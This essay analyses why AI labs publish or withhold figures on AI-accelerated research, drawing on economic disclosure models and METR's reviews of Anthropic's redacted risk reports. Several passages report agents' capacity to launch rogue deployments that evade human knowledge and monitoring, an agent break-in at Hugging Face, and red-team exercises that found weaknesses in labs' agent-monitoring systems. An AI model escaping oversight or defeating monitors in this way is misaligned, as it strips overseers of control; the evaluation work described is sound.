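Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out for students at Stanford, adds a cost of disclosure. The cost can be the work of producing and verifying a figure, or the harm when competitors learn from it. Suppose publishing costs a lab 20 points. A lab exactly at the threshold, T, must do equally well either way:

T − 20 = T ÷ 2

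The left side is what the lab keeps if it publishes. The right side is the average score of all labs below the threshold, which is the value outsiders assign to a silent lab. The solution is T = 40, so labs below 40 stay silent and outsiders value them at 20. A lab at 50 publishes and keeps 30. A lab at 30 would keep only 10 by publishing, so it stays silent and is valued at 20.

In this model, silence is still bad news, but it no longer implies the lowest score, because a silent lab could score anywhere from 0 to 40. The threshold for publishing rises by two points for every point of cost, and once publishing costs 50 points, no lab publishes.

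Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper that the cost may also fall with time. If it fell from 20 points to 10, the threshold would drop from 40 to 20, and the lab at 30 would start to publish. Similarly, a lab may be willing to describe a training method once its competitors have found it themselves. Late publication is therefore not always a sign of bad news.

Dye's 1985 model has no cost of disclosure. Instead, some companies have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Suppose that 10 of 90 labs have never measured their research progress, while the other 80 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 20 labs that score below 25 stay silent. Their average score is 12.5, but outsiders can't tell them from the 10 unmeasured labs, whose true average is 50. The average of all 30 silent labs is 25, so staying silent helps only the labs that score below 25.

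This model describes research acceleration quite well, because Anthropic's index was a prototype in 2026 and no standard method existed. A lab that published nothing might not have built an index. That explanation becomes weaker once a lab has published a figure. If OpenAI stopped updating its monthly success rates, for example, readers would know that it could calculate them.

### Good news for investors, bad news for regulators

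In all of these models, everyone agrees that a score of 80 is better than 40. But when the score is the speed of AI research, people disagree about whether higher is better. An investor would usually welcome the news that AI had tripled a lab's pace, while a regulator might respond with restrictions.

Smith describes a 1990 paper by Wagenhofer that adds a second audience of this kind, someone outside the company who can harm it and is more likely to do so when its news is good. Wagenhofer finds that the company may then disclose only moderate results.

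A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose labs' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors value each silent lab at 42. Publishing is free, but a lab that publishes a score above 82 faces restrictions that lower its value by 60 points, while a silent lab faces none. Labs between 42 and 82 publish, and labs below 42 stay silent because investors would value them less if they published. A lab at 95 would be worth only 35 after the restrictions, so it stays silent too. The silent labs are then the slowest 42% and the fastest 18%, and their average score is 42, which matches the investors' valuation.

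In this example, an outsider who hears nothing from a lab can't tell whether it is far behind or far ahead. Real regulators might investigate a silent lab, which would make silence less attractive. But they would first have to suspect that the lab had something to hide, and they might not have the power to demand the figures.

Competitors are a third audience, and their response depends on what they learn. If a lab reveals progress that only it can use, a competitor may give up some plans. If the lab reveals that coding agents speed up research in general, competitors have a reason to spend more on agents. Smith's lecture covers another 1990 paper, by Darrough and Stoughton, in which disclosing good news can attract a new competitor. When the competitor would probably enter the market anyway, the company gains little by staying silent, so it discloses.

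By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's main competitors were already using agents heavily, so OpenAI probably lost little by revealing that its own researchers did too. Details of what still slows a lab down would be more useful to a competitor, and Anthropic had METR's analysis of this removed before publication. This fits with labs publishing general figures and withholding specific ones. Companies in other industries also withhold specifics. Smith cites a study in which managers on calls with investors sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts of money, locations and dates, which the study attributed to a wish to protect proprietary information.

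The models also assume that published figures are true, or that a lab would be caught lying. But a lab can truthfully report any of several defensible acceleration figures, depending on which break date and baseline it chooses. Outsiders therefore have less reason to be impressed by a high figure, and a lab with honest but modest results has less to gain by publishing them.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

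In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had disclosed. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs, to compare what people did with what they expected others to do.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. Given how receivers behaved, it made sense for senders to withhold bad news.

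Even mild trust is enough to stop unravelling. In the example with scores from 0 to 100 and no cost of disclosure, suppose outsiders assume that a silent lab scores 30. Every lab below 30 then stays silent, and those labs average 15. Outsiders therefore overrate them by 15 points on average, and no lab has a reason to correct the mistake.

The role of feedback matters most for AI labs. Readers can learn to distrust silence if they see each withheld number soon afterwards, but a figure that a lab withholds may never come out. Professional investors and regulators have more at stake than players in an experimental game and may be more suspicious, but they can't question the absence of a figure they don't know exists.

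### Which labs publish what

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published figures on how much of their research AI can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calls on Anthropic and other AI companies to match OpenAI's openness in a "race to the top". The table compares these figures with the labs' results on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual score out of 100 for how much companies disclose about their models.

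| Lab | Figures on automated research | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly success rates, agent use and a staff survey | Down 14 points from 2024 |
| Anthropic | Share of research led by AI in February and August 2026, with figures on oversight and computing power | Down 5 points |
| Google | Success rates for one period | Down 6 points |
| Meta | No series comparable to OpenAI's in Naam's account | Down 29 points, to about half its 2024 score |
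| xAI | As for Meta | 14, the joint lowest score |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | As for Meta | 32 and 26 |
| Zhipu | One account of a single project | Not scored |

The Zhipu example comes from *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese lab, said the lab had taken two weeks to get its GLM-5.3-Flash model running fully on Chinese-made chips, and that an agent based on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work. He thought full recursive self-improvement was still far off, but that a loop in which models improve the systems that run them had begun.

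Such stories can be true and still give little idea of how a lab's research is changing. Tang's account covers one project that went well, and there is no figure for how often similar projects failed. Google has a similar example. According to 吕, the company has built a circuit design proposed by its coding agent AlphaEvolve into its next generation of AI chips. A lab that tells such a story clearly isn't trying to keep its use of agents secret, so if it publishes no regular figures, it may simply not collect them.

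Incident reports are concentrated in even fewer companies. The main cases that became public in the summer of 2026 all involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but METR has documented incidents at all the major AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic let outside investigators in and searched their own records, which makes them look worse than labs that did neither.

Simple disclosure models predict that companies will hide bad news, so they don't easily explain why labs report incidents. Smith notes that managers in other industries often disclose bad news anyway. They may want a reputation for openness, or fear that investors will sue if they keep quiet. OpenAI had another reason to disclose its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already announced it and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Anthropic had no such pressure when it disclosed that its biological safeguards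 had failed, so it more likely wanted a reputation for openness.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. They write 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator, quoted in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. The researchers gather what each company has disclosed, award it a point for each indicator it satisfies and give it a chance to respond.

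| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team compiled the other six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the progress on transparency made in 2024 has been reversed. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. Most published many test results but gave too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

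The fall of 17 points exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The team rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter, so a company that disclosed the same things as before could have lost points. It also scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and all four did badly. The other nine companies averaged about 49, which is still well below 58.

Part of the rise in 2024 also came from a change of method. Companies could add new information to the reports they submitted, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. The improvement was real because that information became public, but scores therefore depend partly on how much effort a company makes for the index. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't.

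According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, yet its score fell only five points, while OpenAI submitted a report and its score fell 14. Refusing to write a report is therefore a poor guide to how much a company discloses elsewhere.

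Some companies also stopped disclosing certain kinds of information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Such gaps are more informative than most silence. Usually a silent company may have nothing to disclose, as in Dye's model, but AI21 Labs had shown that it could produce these figures.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta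 and Alibaba all publish weights, but they averaged only 30.

The index is less useful for judging what labs disclose about their research speed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models scored in the 2025 edition, including o3, Claude 4, Llama 4 and Grok 3. That edition came out nine months before the first scoreboards. Each indicator counts for one point, whether it concerns a usage policy or the computing power behind the model. A company could therefore keep the most important figure private and still rank well by answering many easy questions.

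### Stated and suspected motives

Anthropic says it publishes its figures so that society can decide how to respond to faster AI research, and OpenAI says all labs should have to track and report theirs. 吕 thinks Anthropic also had competitors in mind. On this view, publishing first set a standard for everyone else, and a company that didn't follow might look as though it was hiding something. This is an example of unravelling, although Anthropic wasn't actually first. OpenAI had published its scoreboard eleven days earlier, and Google's chart followed on 30 September.

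Competitive pressure could explain why the three publications appeared within a month. But Anthropic could hardly have built its index from scratch in eleven days, so it had probably started before it saw OpenAI's. Both companies were also in the same public debate about slowing AI down, which gave each a reason to publish that September regardless of what the other did.

The evidence for policy aims is the strongest, because the labs state them openly. OpenAI released its September scoreboard on the same day as an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety frameworks. Anthropic published its measurements five days after Amodei made a similar appeal. A lab that wants new rules has a reason to publish figures that make them seem urgent. It also has a reason to influence which rules lawmakers choose, and OpenAI wants a federal law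 that would override state laws on frontier risks.

The figures could support more than one policy, though. Kahn notes that Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI, but calls this reasoning circular because the danger comes from the same kind of progress. Readers could take evidence of rapid automation as a reason to go faster or to stop, depending on whether they accept Pachocki's argument.

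The evidence that labs publish to attract investors is circumstantial. 吕 quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, as saying that recursive self-improvement is becoming a central reason to invest in AI infrastructure, even though current revenue doesn't justify the spending. If investors think this way, a lab would want to show them that a rising share of its research is automated. The case that labs publish specifically to prepare for a stock market listing is weaker. Yicai reported on 13 September that OpenAI had ruled out going public in 2026, although it could still list later, and private investors would read the same figures.

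Marketing is another plausible motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents. If OpenAI's own researchers rely heavily on its agents, other companies may conclude that the product is worth paying for. But OpenAI also published figures on how often agents fail or need help, which an advertisement would be unlikely to include. A company has more reason to publish such results if it wants lawmakers to trust its figures than if it only wants to sell subscriptions.

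A lab could make its motives matter much less by committing to a fixed set of figures and publication dates before it knew the results. It could no longer wait for a good month before publishing, or drop a measure that had started to look bad. Anthropic has gone partway by saying it intends to keep publishing its measurements, but it hasn't committed to keeping the same definitions. With a firm commitment, outsiders could assume the worst about a missing figure, much as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabelled box of apples.

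## What did outside reviewers find when they saw the private evidence?

METR has checked labs' claims against their private records several times since 2025, mostly at Anthropic. In May and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that automated research posed little risk of catastrophe. But it found that the company's February risk report did not make an adequate case for this, and that the August report understated how much faster research had become. METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

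| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR saw | Limits on publication | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report | Some unpublished material | No specific redactions for METR to comment on | Risk very low, but the report did not adequately support this |
| 19 May | Agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each lab's best internal model and private data | Labs could redact their own information or withdraw silently | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |
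| 5 November | Automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report | The private version and other internal data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Risk low, but acceleration understated and a warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| 5 November | Acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | The same; Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | About twice the earlier pace, mostly because of AI |

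### The case Anthropic made in February

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would lead to a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR checked this argument using material Anthropic had not published, including some from an earlier review.

METR criticised the staff survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer accounts for five percentage points.

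METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what could happen before full automation. AI can speed up research substantially long before it can do all of it, and METR thought this could also contribute to the danger. METR found support for this objection when it examined Anthropic's records in the autumn. Research had accelerated greatly, mainly because AI was assisting researchers rather than working alone.

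METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. By May it also had the results of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence about what customers could do with the model, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's own research, which the company can keep private.

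METR reviewed both the original report and a planned revision, and advises readers to use its review of the original. In March, METR (2026) had already reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. Such revisions can improve a report, but those to the research section came about three months after the first version.

The review also had a gap, because METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave so much of its evidence unpublished.

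### Four labs in one assessment

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose in the public report.

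METR investigated whether the labs' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the labs' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them highly resistant to security and monitoring.

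METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July came close to what METR had described, although OpenAI itself had launched the agents for a test.

The four labs could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But a lab could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth lab had joined and then withdrawn, and a lab with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

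METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Labs also removed some interesting supporting details that were less relevant, and METR did not note those redactions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, so its report does little to show which lab has the most dangerous agents or the weakest safeguards.

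### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says it did so with "noticeably less conviction". One reason was that Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models.

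According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems and had significantly sped up its research. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two.

| Source | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Public report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
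| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "plausible" that the true figure exceeds 2 |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private version | 1.97, based on one leading indicator |

The public wording was true, but like the July system card, it didn't show how far short of a doubling Anthropic was. "Less than two" could mean 1.2x, at which a lab does a year's worth of research in ten months, or 1.97x, at which it needs about six months and three days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

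Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which counts in its favour. Suppose the best estimate was 1.9, with a typical error of 0.4 in either direction. The chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would then be about 40%, or somewhat lower if the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But even a one-in-three chance would have been important news, and readers of the public version could not have guessed it.

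The figure of 1.97 comes from a single leading indicator, a measure that tends to change before the thing it predicts. Other indicators may have given lower values.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

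These conclusions are compatible, because a lab can do research twice as fast while its models are still unable to cause a catastrophe. An early warning is useful only if it comes before they can. Anthropic's decision that it had not reached the threshold depended on a difference much smaller than the company's own uncertainty. METR's review appeared nearly twelve weeks after the risk report, and by then Anthropic had released at least three more models.

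METR had reviewed a different section of the August report, on alignment risk in high-stakes settings, on 20 October, according to METR's *Updates*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises that METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had taken much the same view of the February report, so both reviews supported Anthropic's ratings more than its arguments for them.

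### What Anthropic gave METR

METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, but METR published a summary, which thezvi quotes. The table groups the main items by the question each helps answer.

| Data | Question |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers | Did progress continue after the latest public release? |
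| Training compute in each area | Did more computing power cause the acceleration? |
| Headcount, and which staff contributed to progress | Did hiring cause it? |
| Past gains in the efficiency of training methods, data and hardware use | Did research itself improve faster? |
| Code output, spending on agents and documents on autonomous research | How much of the work does AI do? |
| Surveys by team and about 15 interviews | How do staff think AI affects their work? |

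The records on computing power and hiring are especially valuable because they let a reviewer test other explanations for a rise in the scores.

Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and the agreed scope of the interviews excluded some topics. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own benchmark scores for them, whereas in its spring assessment it could use each lab's best internal model.

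Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, doing some of the analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believes the two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring AI's effect on research speed. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also meant that employees of the company under review helped prepare the evidence.

The data covered three recent models that the public could not use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic disclosed them to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

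METR needed dates for these models to place them on a trend line, and Brinsa notes that METR could use the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. This is a reasonable substitute for a release date when Anthropic never released the model.

### How reliable the 1.9x estimate is

METR's main benchmark estimate is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

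METR found a lasting change in Anthropic's pace of progress more plausible once it included the newer internal models. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. The estimated size of the lasting change depends heavily on the analysis.

| Figure | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| 1.5x to 2.8x | 95% interval, allowing for error in each model's score |
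| 1.1x to 2.9x | Results under different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks |
| 1.4x | The estimate when METR includes other labs' models |
| 1.3x or 3x | Values that would not surprise METR, given all the evidence it saw |

The 95% interval understates the overall uncertainty because it leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale. Stretching or compressing the top of the scale changes the estimated acceleration, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data don't settle which is right. At 1.1x, there would be little acceleration to explain.

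*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a lower acceleration when other labs' models are included, which may have to do with Anthropic's starting point. For example, if Anthropic's best model gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, its acceleration would be 1.9x. If the best models from all labs together went from 13.5 to 19 points a year, their acceleration would be only 1.4x. In that case, Anthropic would have been catching up with other labs as well as speeding up. METR itself warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

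The combined trend may instead miss the latest progress by Anthropic's competitors, because METR had scores for Anthropic's newest internal models but presumably not for theirs.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR presents the range from 1.3x to 3x as part of a subjective conclusion, though thezvi calls it a confidence interval. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project agreed with the central estimate.

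That estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what counts as a correct answer. The benchmark scores alone can't support it, because they are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's belief that the pace had roughly doubled probably depends a good deal on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

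Before it saw the data, METR would have found a large acceleration surprising. Research usually gets harder as the easier ideas run out, and AI progress also depends on training models with more and more computing power. To double the pace of progress despite this, a lab would need a remarkable increase in something else.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic could still have used much more compute every year, but growth at a steady rate would not explain the acceleration. If a lab triples its training compute two years in a row, each increase helps about equally.

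Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have several causes, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

METR's own estimate, for October 2026 alone, is about 80%. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes this figure as very uncertain. The estimate is a subjective judgement, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to compare the explanations. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards.

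AI's share of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling that the company can attribute to AI. At 1.9x, progress is 90% faster. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, a rough calculation gives a 72% speedup from AI, or about 1.7x. For AI's part alone to reach 2x, the total acceleration would have to be 2.25x, which is well within METR's range.

The answer also depends on how one reads the policy. If AI's contribution must double the pace by itself, METR's central figures put Anthropic below the threshold in October. If the total pace must double, with AI as the main cause, Anthropic was at or very near the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. In its last system card before the assessment ended, for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic concluded that it had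 not.

A speedup measured against a lab's past pace can also differ from one measured against its likely pace without AI. Benzinga words the August claim as the second kind of comparison. Suppose research would have slowed by 20% without AI because ideas were getting harder to find, but AI doubled that slower pace. The lab would then be working at 1.6 times its earlier pace (0.8 × 2). Someone could truthfully report either 2x or 1.6x, so anyone publishing a figure needs to state which comparison they used.

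METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently, AI may soon take over more research tasks, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. On the other hand, METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and an index of tasks with checkable answers may exaggerate how much models have improved at other work.

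METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or better methods would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its view of these possible limits several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its conclusion. It could have missed a bottleneck, because it had eleven weeks to look and the interviews excluded some subjects.

### Why METR discounts a twelvefold gain

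In October, Anthropic staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. On average, they reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers, and because an individual's gain is not the same as a company's. Early votes may also influence later ones, since people can see which reactions their colleagues have already left on a Slack message. An average can also hide what most people think. If nine people answer 5x and one answers 75x, the average is 12x.

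The polls could be accurate and still consistent with METR's estimate. If researchers do half of the work on a project 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, the project moves only 1.8 times as fast.

METR (2026) had already studied self-reported gains more generally in a survey published in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2. Someone who writes three reports in the time one used to take has not tripled the value of their work if only one was needed. METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

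Measures of output also require assumptions. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa analysed Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at the company could produce. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful. He noted that others at METR disagreed with him and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

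METR regards the interviews and surveys as consistent with a doubling caused by AI. This is a modest claim, because staff would probably also report large gains if the true acceleration were 1.5x or 3x.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

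METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and short descriptions elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that was important for its conclusions, though some redactions are hard to describe without revealing sensitive information. Readers can use these descriptions to see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but not to judge how strong that evidence is.

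Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw all of the evidence were unsure how to combine it into an overall picture. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might have interpreted the same records differently. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A year earlier, Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026, METR instead passed on Anthropic's reason for redacting without endorsing it. The subject had also changed from whether models might sabotage people's work to how a company speeds up its research, and information about the latter is much more valuable to a competitor.

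### Anthropic's defence and the objections to it

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, responded on the day METR's reports appeared. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

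McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would speed up other developers and increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though he was still considering the arguments on both sides.

His argument is most convincing for technical details. For example, if Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, describing it could speed up every other lab. The argument is less convincing for the size of the acceleration, but NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

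The argument doesn't explain the wording of the August report either. Anthropic could have told the public that its research might already be twice as fast without revealing why. Readers would then have known that the company might have reached its threshold.

Evidence can also be shared without giving it to competitors. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise. The newsletter supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that lawmakers should ask for the full report. They could then question both METR and the company about the redacted evidence. The public would still have to trust a summary, but it would no longer come only from a reviewer who worked on the company's terms.

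On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of progress inside the company, its position relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new safety and security measures. To answer METR's criticism, the analysis would need a range for the acceleration and an estimate of AI's share, not just another finding that the company is above or below 2x.

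### METR's money and its dependence on access

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from labs for its assessments. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive financially if a lab stopped working with it. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

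Access is the greater source of dependence, because METR can't buy it elsewhere. In its report on the four labs, METR admits that needing good relationships with companies affected how it designed the process and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. A commenter on the summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

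METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence that it can still be critical. METR rejected the reasoning in the February report and concluded that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic continued to cooperate after the first criticism. This record doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as softer wording, or show how a lab less willing to accept criticism would treat METR.

At the time of the assessment, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market later in November, according to KSL. A high estimate was not necessarily bad news for the company, since investors might welcome it. METR had no financial reason to please those investors, but Anthropic chose which evidence METR could read.

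Labs also have to trust METR to protect their confidential information. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Still, a reviewer that holds private data from several competing labs is an attractive target, which gives labs a reason to limit what they share.

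### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company on a continuing basis. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from this plan and began well before it, but he considers the assessment a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful.

METR has already tried shorter placements. In March 2026, it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. These exercises tested safeguards directly, whereas reviewing a risk report mostly involves testing its argument.

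An evaluator who is always present could solve some of the problems with the August report. If METR had been able to compare the public and private versions before publication, it could have objected to "not yet by a factor of 2" in August instead of November. It could also have followed the internal models as they appeared, rather than reconstructing a year of progress in eleven weeks.

Permanent access may make dependence worse, however, since evaluators who work beside a lab's staff every day may find it harder to criticise them. Much will depend on what embedded evaluators may publish and whether they need the lab's approval. If a lab can redact their evidence as freely as Anthropic redacted METR's, the evaluators will learn more, and learn it sooner, but readers will still have to take their conclusions on trust.

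## Have the published figures made outsiders better informed?

The figures that labs published in 2026 gave outsiders a much better idea of which tasks agents can finish, but a poor idea of how much AI was speeding up research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised many forecasters. They now disagree about what caused the speedup, and most of the data that could settle the question are private.

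### How to tell whether a figure is informative

A published figure makes outsiders better informed if it helps them forecast more accurately or choose between explanations, such as whether a lab sped up because of its agents or because it bought more chips. A figure can attract a lot of attention without doing either. It is more useful if someone outside the lab can check it.

The most direct test would be to show a lab's scoreboard to half of a group of forecasters, ask all of them how much the lab's models will improve over the next six months, and later compare the two halves' errors. OpenAI published the first scoreboard in September, so no such experiment could have finished by November. Forecasters' predictions before METR's assessment, and their reactions to it, are weaker evidence but are available.

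### Forecasts from before METR's assessment

When Mythos Preview was new, well-known forecasters thought Anthropic's staff were overestimating how much AI helped them. Benjamin Todd, who founded the non-profit 80,000 Hours, noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the reported productivity gain had risen from about 2x with Opus 4.6 in February to 4x with Mythos. At that pace it would grow 16-fold in a year. He took the growth seriously but doubted the absolute size of the gain, because programmers in METR's trial had badly overestimated how much AI helped them.

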